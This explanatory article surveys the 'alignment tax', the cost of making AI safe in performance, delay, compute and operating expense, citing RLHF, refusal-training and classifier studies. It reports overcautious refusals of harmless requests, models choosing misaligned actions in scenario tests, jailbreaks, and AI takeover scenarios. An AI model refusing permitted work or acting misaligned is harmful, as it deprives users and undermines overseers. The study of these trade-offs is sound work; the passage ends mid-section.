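# The components of the alignment tax: performance loss, delay, compute and operating cost

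## What the alignment tax is and what it consists of

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost of building and running a safe AI system compared with an equally capable system built without the safety work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. Much of the cost is not financial. The reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the vocabulary of AI safety developed, also lists developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance.

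Suppose a company's chatbot will answer any question, including how to culture a dangerous bacterium. The company wants it to decline that question but still help a biology student with homework. It pays people to write and rate sample answers, retrains the model on their work, and launches three months late. The retrained model is slightly worse at translation. A separate program now checks every conversation for danger, which uses computing power on every question and sometimes blocks the student by mistake. The company's alignment tax is the sum of its disadvantages compared with a rival that skipped all of this: a more expensive product, a three-month delay, worse translations, and more students annoyed at being blocked.

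### How developers build a language model

The example simplifies a process that has several stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a large neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to shape how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of fine-tuning in which people compare the model's answers. The developer uses those comparisons to train a "reward model" that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

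Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A classifier here is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers for harmful content, like the checking program in the example. An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, that its developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run it, retrain it and leave out any classifier the developer used with it.

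### From a delay to a loss of ability

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, human-like competence. The careful project hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The reckless project takes every possible shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. The two projects have similar computing power and the same ideas about how to make AI capable.

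In the Alignment Forum version of the essay, Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that must happen one after another, so extra staff cannot shorten it. If the reckless project would take two years, the careful one needs at least three. If it would take ten, the careful one needs at least twelve, because two years is less than half the length of any project longer than four years.

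Yudkowsky argued mostly by analogy. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and that NASA has produced almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also listed concrete causes of delay. The people who must approve the AI's major actions can only work so fast, and the team may have to build a separate AI to inspect the main one. When something strange happens, a careful team stops to find out why, while a reckless team would try patches until the system seemed to run. Anyone who has managed a software project would find the direction of the claim hard to dispute, but none of these points is a measurement, and Yudkowsky presented the 50% as a working premise.

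Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and one of the principal architects of RLHF, named the idea in a 2019 talk. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to that talk and records that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He probably meant the 2017 essay, since it is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His emphasis was on a gap in ability, whereas Yudkowsky had written about time.

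*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) divides the project of making AI go well into making it aligned, making it competent and coping with its effects on the world. When Christiano posted the slides, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that the alignment tax applied only to the first of these. By that definition, a company that pays to make its chatbot's arithmetic more accurate is paying for competence, not alignment tax, while a company that pays to stop its chatbot from deceiving users is paying the tax. Plenty of real work falls in between, which is one reason estimates of the tax differ.

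Christiano saw two ways to respond to the alignment tax. The first is to pay it, which requires companies and governments to accept extra cost or delay before they deploy a system. The EA Forum entry divides this response into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups coordinate so that they all pay. The second is to reduce the tax through research, so that paying it takes less willingness. Researchers can improve the kinds of AI that are easier to align until those kinds are competitive, or find ways to align the kinds that everyone already builds. Christiano's example was a choice between systems whose beliefs people can inspect and opaque systems produced by heavy optimization. Someone who thinks the inspectable systems are easier to align can lower the tax by making them work better.

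The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a system loses no performance by being aligned, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a total tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and no AI at all. According to the entry, reality will probably fall somewhere between. Both extremes are defined by performance alone, though. A system could lose no performance and still arrive two years late or cost twice as much to run, which would give its developer a strong reason to skip the alignment work.

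### The narrow sense: points lost on a test

Machine-learning researchers have since taken up the phrase in a narrower sense. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reduces the tax to a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general benchmarks, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. If the score falls from 80 to 77, the tax is three points. This measure is appealing because anyone who has both models can compute it. But it leaves out the months of delay, the salaries and the classifiers, as well as how much safety the developer gained. A developer who stops safety training early will probably record a smaller tax and have a less safe model.

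*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) addresses that last problem by fixing the level of safety first. It takes one risk, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safety training), and sets an acceptable failure rate. It then treats the effort needed to reach that rate and the capability lost in doing so as separate quantities, and uses "alignment tax" only for the lost capability.

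The effort follows its own patterns as models grow. Canale reanalyzed public data on Pythia, a family of small open models, and found that the computing power needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ measures the scale of the model. A model ten times larger would need about four times the defensive computing. In a pilot on another open family, Qwen2.5, the effort of correcting false answers hardly changed between models of 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single training recipe on open models, and Canale makes no claim about the largest commercial systems. Still, a small loss of points shows little about how much work went into keeping it small. A company deciding whether to do that work has to count both the lost performance and the work itself, so the wide sense of the term is the useful one for questions about competition.

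### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, divided the wide sense into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax exists when the aligned model is worse at some capability than the unaligned pretrained model. Leike preferred to express the loss as the extra inference compute needed to make up for it, which converts a drop in test scores into a monetary cost.

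Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computing power, the software for RLHF, and pay for the people who supply the feedback. Leike estimated them at a modest fraction of the underlying model's cost.

The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. According to Leike, the team first collects prompts and demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations. It then gathers comparisons between answers, trains reward models on them, runs reinforcement learning and has people evaluate the result. Each step usually needs debugging and a few repeats. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3, its 2020 model, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. By the time Leike wrote, it could produce a fairly good model within three months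 because it could reuse much of the data and code.

The drop from nine months to three is rare evidence about the delay Yudkowsky predicted, but it doesn't settle whether he was right, because his claim was about later systems that take on tasks people struggle to evaluate. Leike warned against counting the drop as evidence against Yudkowsky. The shortcut works as long as the same techniques keep working, and Leike expected them to fail once models take on such tasks. Developers would then need AI systems to help with the evaluation, and the infrastructure for that was still being built.

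Any of these taxes could in principle be negative. Leike noted that alignment fine-tuning sometimes raised benchmark scores, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, which "aren't trying to help you". *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and proposes that a world in which alignment makes systems more capable is a better best case than one with no tax. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy". If a developer can give assurances that its system complies with the law, everyone who builds or uses it may face less legal liability. The paper's evidence is thinner than Leike's, since it treats the effect of such work on performance as an open empirical question. Leike also pointed out that his customer comparison covered instruction-following but left out content restrictions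 and other safeguards, which may carry a tax of their own.

### Where the two lists meet

Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier drawn up a similar list, without using the word "tax", in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), which asked what a safe AI system needs to compete with unsafe ones. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others, or not much later. He also defined a matching kind of competition for each. A date competition, for example, is one that being early helps to win. He added that most real competitions are all three in varying degrees.

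The lists fit together because both describe the same gap. Leike measured what a system loses by being aligned, and Kokotajlo asked whether the system can still win despite that loss. Leike's performance, development and time to deployment correspond to Kokotajlo's performance, cost and date, though the last pair differs slightly. Leike counts time only from the end of pretraining, so he would leave out the delay if a company postponed the training run itself for safety, whereas Kokotajlo's date includes it.

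Two costs fit less neatly.

| Part of the tax | When the developer pays it | In Leike's list | In Kokotajlo's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance loss | In the quality of the released model's answers | Performance | Performance |
| Development cost | Before release | Development | Cost (to build) |
| Delay | Before training, internal use or release | Time to deployment | Date |
| Operating cost | At every use | Performance, as extra inference computing | Cost (to operate) |
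| Withheld capability | For as long as the restriction stands | Performance | Performance |

Operating cost is whatever extra computing, waiting time or staff the safe system needs each time someone uses it. Leike filed extra inference computing under performance, and Kokotajlo put the cost of operating a system together with the cost of building it. Both choices are reasonable, but they obscure the difference between one-time spending and spending that grows with use. Suppose one safety measure costs $10 million in research and nothing afterward, and another costs nothing to develop but adds a tenth of a cent to each answer. After ten billion answers the developer has spent the same on both, and from then on only the cost of the second keeps growing. This difference matters more in the AI industry than in most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an industry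 in which training a leading model often costs more than $100 million up front, while the cost of one more page of good prose or code approaches zero. When each answer costs so little, even a cheap check can add a noticeable percentage. A developer under pressure can also switch off such a check immediately, but it cannot recover months already spent on testing.

Withheld capability covers things the model or product could do but that the developer blocks, limits to vetted users or does not ship. Leike also counted this as a performance tax. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses, so it performed worse for those users than it could have.

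To a frustrated customer, an ability damaged by safety training and one blocked by a classifier look the same, but they differ for the developer. When safety training damages a model's translation, everyone loses the ability, and the developer may not find out until someone runs the right benchmark. When a classifier blocks questions about bacteria, the knowledge is still in the model, and the developer can open it to a hospital laboratory, or to everybody, without further training. A benchmark run on the model without its classifier would show no loss. A blocked student, however, notices immediately, and may have encountered a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard wrongly stops.

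### A 100-day delay in three different races

Kokotajlo came up with his distinctions while considering the worry that unaligned AIs would outcompete aligned ones because they would be willing to cut ethical corners. In his account, how much each kind of competitiveness matters depends on the type of race. He illustrated this with three possible futures, which he said were not the ones he thought most likely.

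In the scenario he called FOOM, an AI system that reaches a certain level improves very rapidly and becomes very cheap, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project building a system twice as capable and half as expensive as its rival's would still lose if it needed 100 days longer. A safety team that added 100 days of testing would therefore give the rival that advantage, even if the testing cost nothing and did not weaken the system.

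In his Gradual Economic Takeover scenario, billions of AI agents come to make up most of the economy over decades, and no single company or government dominates. The values that prevail are those of the most popular designs, and popularity depends on quality and price. A 100-day delay would hardly matter in this scenario, but an operating cost that made safe agents a few percent more expensive would matter a great deal, because buyers would have decades to gradually switch to cheaper agents.

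In the Final Conflict, several factions spend almost a decade outmaneuvering one another through propaganda and by making and breaking alliances. The side with the cleverest AI advisers wins, and price matters much less. The most damaging parts of the tax are therefore performance loss, which makes the advisers worse, and withheld capability, which stops them from giving certain advice.

The ranking of safety methods changes with the scenario. Kokotajlo judged that value learning, which means training advanced AI to have human values, would be slow to get right but would add little expense and sacrifice little performance. That would suit a gradual takeover but be fatal in FOOM. He expected iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers train AI to imitate humans and then scale it up step by step while trying to keep it aligned, to be ready reasonably soon but to be weaker and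 more expensive. Those drawbacks would matter little to a project that only had to cross the FOOM threshold first. Impact regularization, the design of systems that deliberately avoid large effects on the world, might do well in an ordinary economy but badly in a Final Conflict, because an adviser to a world leader has to have an impact to be useful. He called these verdicts "mere hot takes", but the ranking could still depend on the scenario even if several of them were wrong.

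Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for a race in which dates matter moderately, and did not conclude that slower races are always safer. If a race is too short, there is no time for alignment. Given enough time, many designs appear, and small advantages in price and performance can decide the outcome, including advantages gained by dropping things people value.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes a bleaker view of delay. It treats the alignment tax as a burden on the speed of development, and in its model of the race to AGI, waiting has no value as a hedge if ruin is equally likely whoever gets there first. That condition doesn't hold for Yudkowsky's careful project, which had a better chance of a good outcome than the reckless one, so the 100 days have some benefit, though it may be lost if the careful project loses the race.

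Leike considered AI systems that do alignment research. These would not compete for customers, so a performance tax that would ruin a commercial product might be quite tolerable. Suppose the research needed for each new generation of AI would take computing worth 1% of that generation's development cost. A tax of 1,000% would make the research eleven times as expensive, or 11% of the development cost, which a developer could afford. This holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the current one's, since otherwise the taxes compound. Delay is still dangerous, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, the remaining option is to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

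Leike expected customers in commercial markets to leave for less aligned competitors, but customers can react only to what they notice. For each part of the tax, it therefore helps to ask who notices the burden (users, investors waiting for a launch, rivals, or only the staff who do the work) and who would notice if the company quietly cut the safety work. These may be different people. When a safety classifier blocks a student's homework question, the student notices within seconds and would be glad if the classifier were removed. If the company shortened its testing from a month to a week, the student would notice only that the product arrived sooner.

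## Benchmark scores lost in safety training

Performance loss is the easiest part of the alignment tax to measure because it only requires comparing test scores. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022 and reported a large loss and a way to recover most of it.

### What human feedback cost GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, mostly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. They trained GPT-3 on this data with RLHF and tested the original and retrained models on public language benchmarks. The scores below are for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

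| Test | GPT-3 | After plain RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points and the translation score by a third. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that it gave anyone who needed translations a reason to choose the unaligned model.

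To reduce the loss in benchmark scores, the InstructGPT team mixed reinforcement learning with additional updates that trained the model to predict text from its pretraining data. They also tried strengthening RLHF's existing penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. On a small version of the model, raising that penalty to 100 times its default strength didn't fully restore the scores, and the model got much worse at earning the reward. Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time, though the final run still used less than 2% of the compute needed to train GPT-3.

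The share of the loss that the repair recovered depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the model trained with plain RLHF scored 13.08, and the repaired model scored only 15.23. Part of this gap may come from answer format. DROP and SQuADv2 score the overlap between the model's words and a short expected answer, so a model that has learned to reply in helpful sentences can lose points even when its answer is correct. Worked examples show the model which format to use.

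The contractors nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers, even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had worked examples to imitate.

GPT-3 continues a text, which is often different from doing what the text asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts of a similar kind, while InstructGPT wrote the story. On tasks where the answer should stay within the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 did so 41% of the time. The tests whose scores fell most also had little to do with what customers wanted. Questions about a supplied passage made up 2.6% of the prompts in one of the training sets, and open-ended writing made up 45.6%.

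### What refusal training cost three reasoning models

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT mainly to be helpful and let it comply with harmful requests. When a prompt told it to be biased, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' benchmark scores fall when they are taught to refuse.

The study tested three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO32B, all started as the same ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but received different reasoning training. That training made them better at mathematics and science, but also more willing to answer harmful questions.

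Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model separately on each of two safety datasets, making five passes through 1,000 examples. SafeChain pairs harmful questions with long, varied reasoning and a refusal. In DirectRefusal, which the team built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!"

To measure reasoning, they averaged accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems of mixed difficulty). To measure harmfulness, they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate model judge what percentage of the answers were harmful. These are the results for s1.1-32B, with the original Qwen model for comparison:

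| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

Average accuracy fell from 63.40 before safety training to 56.31 after SafeChain, a tax of 7.09 points, and to 32.49 after DirectRefusal, a tax of 30.91 points. SafeChain lost about a quarter of a point of accuracy for each point of harmfulness it removed, compared with half a point for DirectRefusal. But the SafeChain model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time, nearly twice as often as Qwen had before any reasoning training. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the resulting model reasoned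 worse than Qwen. A plausible explanation is that training on a thousand examples, each with one sentence of thinking, taught the model to stop thinking.

SafeChain's 7.09-point loss is less reliable than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from three problems on AIME24. That benchmark has only thirty problems, so losing three lowered the score from 40% to 30%. The DirectRefusal loss is much harder to attribute to chance, since the model solved 214 fewer problems on MATH500 alone.

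On the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported reasoning accuracy for GPQA only.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after SafeChain | GPQA after DirectRefusal | Harmful before | Harmful after SafeChain | Harmful after DirectRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 | 54.55 | 40.40 | 50.70 | 42.10 | 6.30 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 41.41 | 34.85 | 29.50 | 30.50 | 1.20 |

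LIMO32B lost eight points after training on SafeChain and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, and its harmfulness fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain lowered its score so little because the dataset's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, so the style was already familiar.

These experiments used a crude method. Each DirectRefusal run took ten minutes on eight GPUs and included no ordinary reasoning problems to maintain the model's reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to safety training by reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used for its own model, but they still concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluation and safety methods fail, is more cautious and recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together without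 assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Why later training overwrites earlier skill

A model uses largely the same parameters for arithmetic, translation and refusals. Training changes them in small steps:

1. The developer shows the model a harmful question together with the refusal it should give, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model considers that refusal unlikely.
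2. The developer computes the gradient of the loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases.
3. Every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. The same move changes the loss on every other task. If the gradient for mathematics problems is $g_{\text{math}}$, the mathematics loss changes by approximately $-\eta \langle g_{\text{math}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. When that sum is negative, the model gets worse at mathematics.
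5. The safety data contain no mathematics problems, so nothing in the next step undoes the damage, and the following steps can add to it.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with loss gradients $g_{\text{math}} = (1, 0)$ for mathematics and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-3, 4)$ for safety. A safety training update with a step size of 0.01 moves the parameters by (0.03, −0.04). The safety loss falls by about 0.25 and the mathematics loss rises by 0.03. After a few hundred such steps, the model may be much worse at mathematics.

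This also explains why Ouyang and colleagues' repair worked. Pretraining text contains examples of the old skills, so updates on it counteract the damage from the new training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, which proposes gradient projection as a remedy, presents this interference as one of several causes of the tax. Poor data and badly calibrated refusals can also lower scores.

Unfamiliar training data may make the interference worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests Huang and colleagues' suspicion about style by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output before training on them. With DirectRefusal as the starting data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over plain fine-tuning. The model lost more reasoning ability when the data was further from its own style.

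### Removing the part of the update that does the damage

Gradient projection changes the update itself. Before each step, the developer removes the part of the safety gradient that would change the loss on the skills to be protected:

$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_{j} \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j \rangle\, u_j$$

The $u_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of those skills. In the two-parameter example, the only protected direction is (1, 0), so the safety gradient shrinks from (−3, 4) to (0, 4). Each step then leaves the mathematics loss unchanged but lowers the safety loss by 0.16 instead of 0.25, a little over a third less.

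A real model has billions of parameters and far too many skills to protect one by one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* estimates the protected directions from two small sets of examples, one of helpful answers and one about truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples from each were enough. The protected directions shift as the model changes, so the method recomputes them every few steps. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples:

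| Test | Before | After plain safety training | With gradient projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately misleading wording) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 |

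The tax on IFEval fell from 7.03 points to 1.30, while the model's safety score on StrongReject dropped by about three points. The AdvGLUE score hardly recovered. The method protects only what its reference examples represent, and neither set of examples covered misleading wording. It also worked less well on Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where plain safety training lowered the IFEval score by ten points and projection recovered three of them.

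Projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so a developer who uses it has a higher development cost but a smaller performance loss. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, the remedy closest to InstructGPT's, took 4 hours 5 minutes and did worse, cutting StrongReject to 70.38 and IFEval to 53.42.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two remedies. The method trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together and corrects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, leaving updates that help both unchanged. On DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters released in January 2025, a combined score for safe answers and safe reasoning rose from 47.11 to 78.40, while the MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, a tax of 1.34 points.

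Sun and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The only general test in their comparison at that size is MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, whereas Huang and colleagues had found the damage in reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five general tests fell by less than a point, but one coding test fell from 39.76 to 33.73. General scores also don't measure unnecessary refusals, which users notice. The trained 7-billion-parameter model refused 22% of harmless test requests, up from under 5%.

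### Teaching alignment during pretraining

If safety training damages skills because it comes last, a developer could start it earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. About 1% of one model's text consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

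The team then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the synthetic documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions whose scenarios had no matching documents, the synthetic documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Most of the difference remained after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the synthetic documents.

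In a study by Tice and colleagues, the average score across seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the synthetic documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when the team added them only near the end. Some scores fell further. With documents throughout, the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Adding the documents late avoided the loss on ARC Easy but lowered the MMLU score by six points. Tice and colleagues call the effect on capabilities marginal. A company that sells reasoning would not describe an eleven-point loss that way, although many would accept it for such a large drop in misaligned choices.

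Some of the loss may be noise, because the team had the resources for only one training run per model and could not tell how much scores vary by chance. The ordinary text also came from a collection that its makers had tuned for high scores on several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered the scores. And a model of this size choosing between two written options is very different from a commercial system acting on its own.

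### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example. Every leading lab adopted RLHF because it makes models more useful, including some labs that, according to the essay, may care little about safety. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which RLHF lowered the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and raised those of larger models.

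InstructGPT partly supports the claim, since its final HellaSwag score was higher than GPT-3's. But size alone doesn't remove the tax. At 175 billion parameters, plain RLHF still lowered the SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points, and recovering them required the pretraining mix.

One reader of the essay argued that the gain comes from training for helpfulness, which uses the same method as training for harmlessness, and expected capabilities to hold steady or improve if raters rewarded only helpful answers. Another pointed out that money spent on alignment could have bought capability elsewhere, so even a technique that raises scores carries a tax if there is a cheaper way to raise them. A third objected that RLHF teaches a model to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, which hides any remaining failures. The essay's defenders conceded that RLHF is far from perfect but insisted that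 some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability.

Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. An RLHF model seems to gain more than it loses when compared with a raw pretrained model, which merely continues text, but it probably carries a tax when compared with a model that had the same helpfulness training and no safety training. The second comparison matters more for competition between companies, because a rival that does less for safety will still make its product helpful. Definitions also cause confusion, because Sun and colleagues count any improvement as a tax of zero, so their formula cannot produce a negative tax.

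*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives evidence against a negative tax in agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Across all the training set-ups it compared, safer agents tended to be less helpful ($R^2 = 0.77$, meaning that differences in safety accounted for about three quarters of the variation in helpfulness). No set-up clearly improved both, even when training optimized for both at once. This is a little surprising, because an agent could usually score well on both by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, without acting on its own.

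### No published measurement of a 2026 frontier model

No one appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 frontier model before and after its safety training. The largest model with such a comparison is probably DeepSeek-R1, which was almost two years old when Sun and colleagues reported on it.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of how safety training affects different languages, explains why outsiders struggle to measure the loss. To isolate the effect of safety training, a researcher needs the unaligned model as a baseline. Without it, they can't distinguish damage from weaknesses the model already had. For a closed commercial model, only the developer has that baseline. Experiments on open models often start from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its maker's own fine-tuning, so the gradient-projection results show the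 alignment tax of an extra round of safety training.

The closest thing to a measurement of this loss in frontier models concerns classifiers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity tasks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on them, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. For the later 5.1 versions, Vellum, an AI software company that relayed Anthropic's figures, described Fable as scoring 55.8% on a test of agents that work through a command line, five points below Mythos. The two 5.1 versions are the same underlying model, so the gap measures withheld capability and not the effect of safety training.

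The classifiers also complicate outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its main index on Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8 instead. The published score therefore combines results from both models.

### Converting lost points into compute

A seven-point loss on a test is hard to convert into a cost. Leike's preferred unit, extra inference compute, makes this easier. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a T% tax means that the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned model's performance. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers the same question n times and the system keeps the best answer.

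Leike's first example is a model that needs best-of-2 on every task. It runs twice where the unaligned model would run once, and the extra run is a tax of 100%. His second example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, for which he calculated the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%.

Using best-of-4 on 10% of tasks is a 30% tax if runs are counted as in Leike's first example. On 100 tasks, the unaligned model uses 100 runs, while the aligned model uses one run on each of 90 tasks and four on each of the other ten, which makes 130. Leike's 40% is correct if the four runs are in addition to the first one, for instance because a checker rejects the original answer and the system makes four new attempts. The total is then 90 + 50 = 140 runs. In general, using best-of-n on a share $p$ of tasks adds $p(n-1)$ if the first run counts among the $n$, and $pn$ if it doesn't. The $pn$ rule contradicts Leike's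 first example, because it would make best-of-2 on every task a 200% tax rather than 100%.

The conversion gives a rough estimate of the tax for the AIME24 results of Huang and colleagues, assuming that every problem is equally hard for the model and that the system always recognizes a correct answer. After SafeChain, s1.1-32B solved 30% of the problems, so two attempts at each would solve 51%. To regain its original 40%, it would need a second attempt on about half of the problems, a tax of roughly 50%. After DirectRefusal, it solved 13% and would need between three and four attempts at every problem, a tax of about 260%. The true figures are probably higher, because real problems vary in difficulty and more attempts don't help with problems the model can no longer solve.

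The tax in this unit was negative for following instructions. Leike thought that customers who preferred InstructGPT would probably still prefer it even if the pretrained model had much more inference compute. He also thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API, which lets their own software call the model, can easily switch suppliers.

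## The running cost of Anthropic's safety classifiers

Leike's 10% was a guess about what customers would tolerate. By 2025 he worked at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated that a pair of safety classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later Anthropic had a replacement that added about 1%.

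### One check before the answer and one after

Each of these classifiers is a language model fine-tuned to score how likely a text is to be harmful. Sharma and colleagues used two with Claude. The input classifier processes everything the user has sent and can block the request before Claude answers. The output classifier scores the answer. The team trained both on examples that other models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics about chemical weapons.

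That training is a development cost. The operating cost comes from running the classifiers on every token (a word or part of a word) of every conversation. Checking a cake recipe costs as much as checking an equally long question about nerve agents, because the system can't distinguish them before it runs the check.

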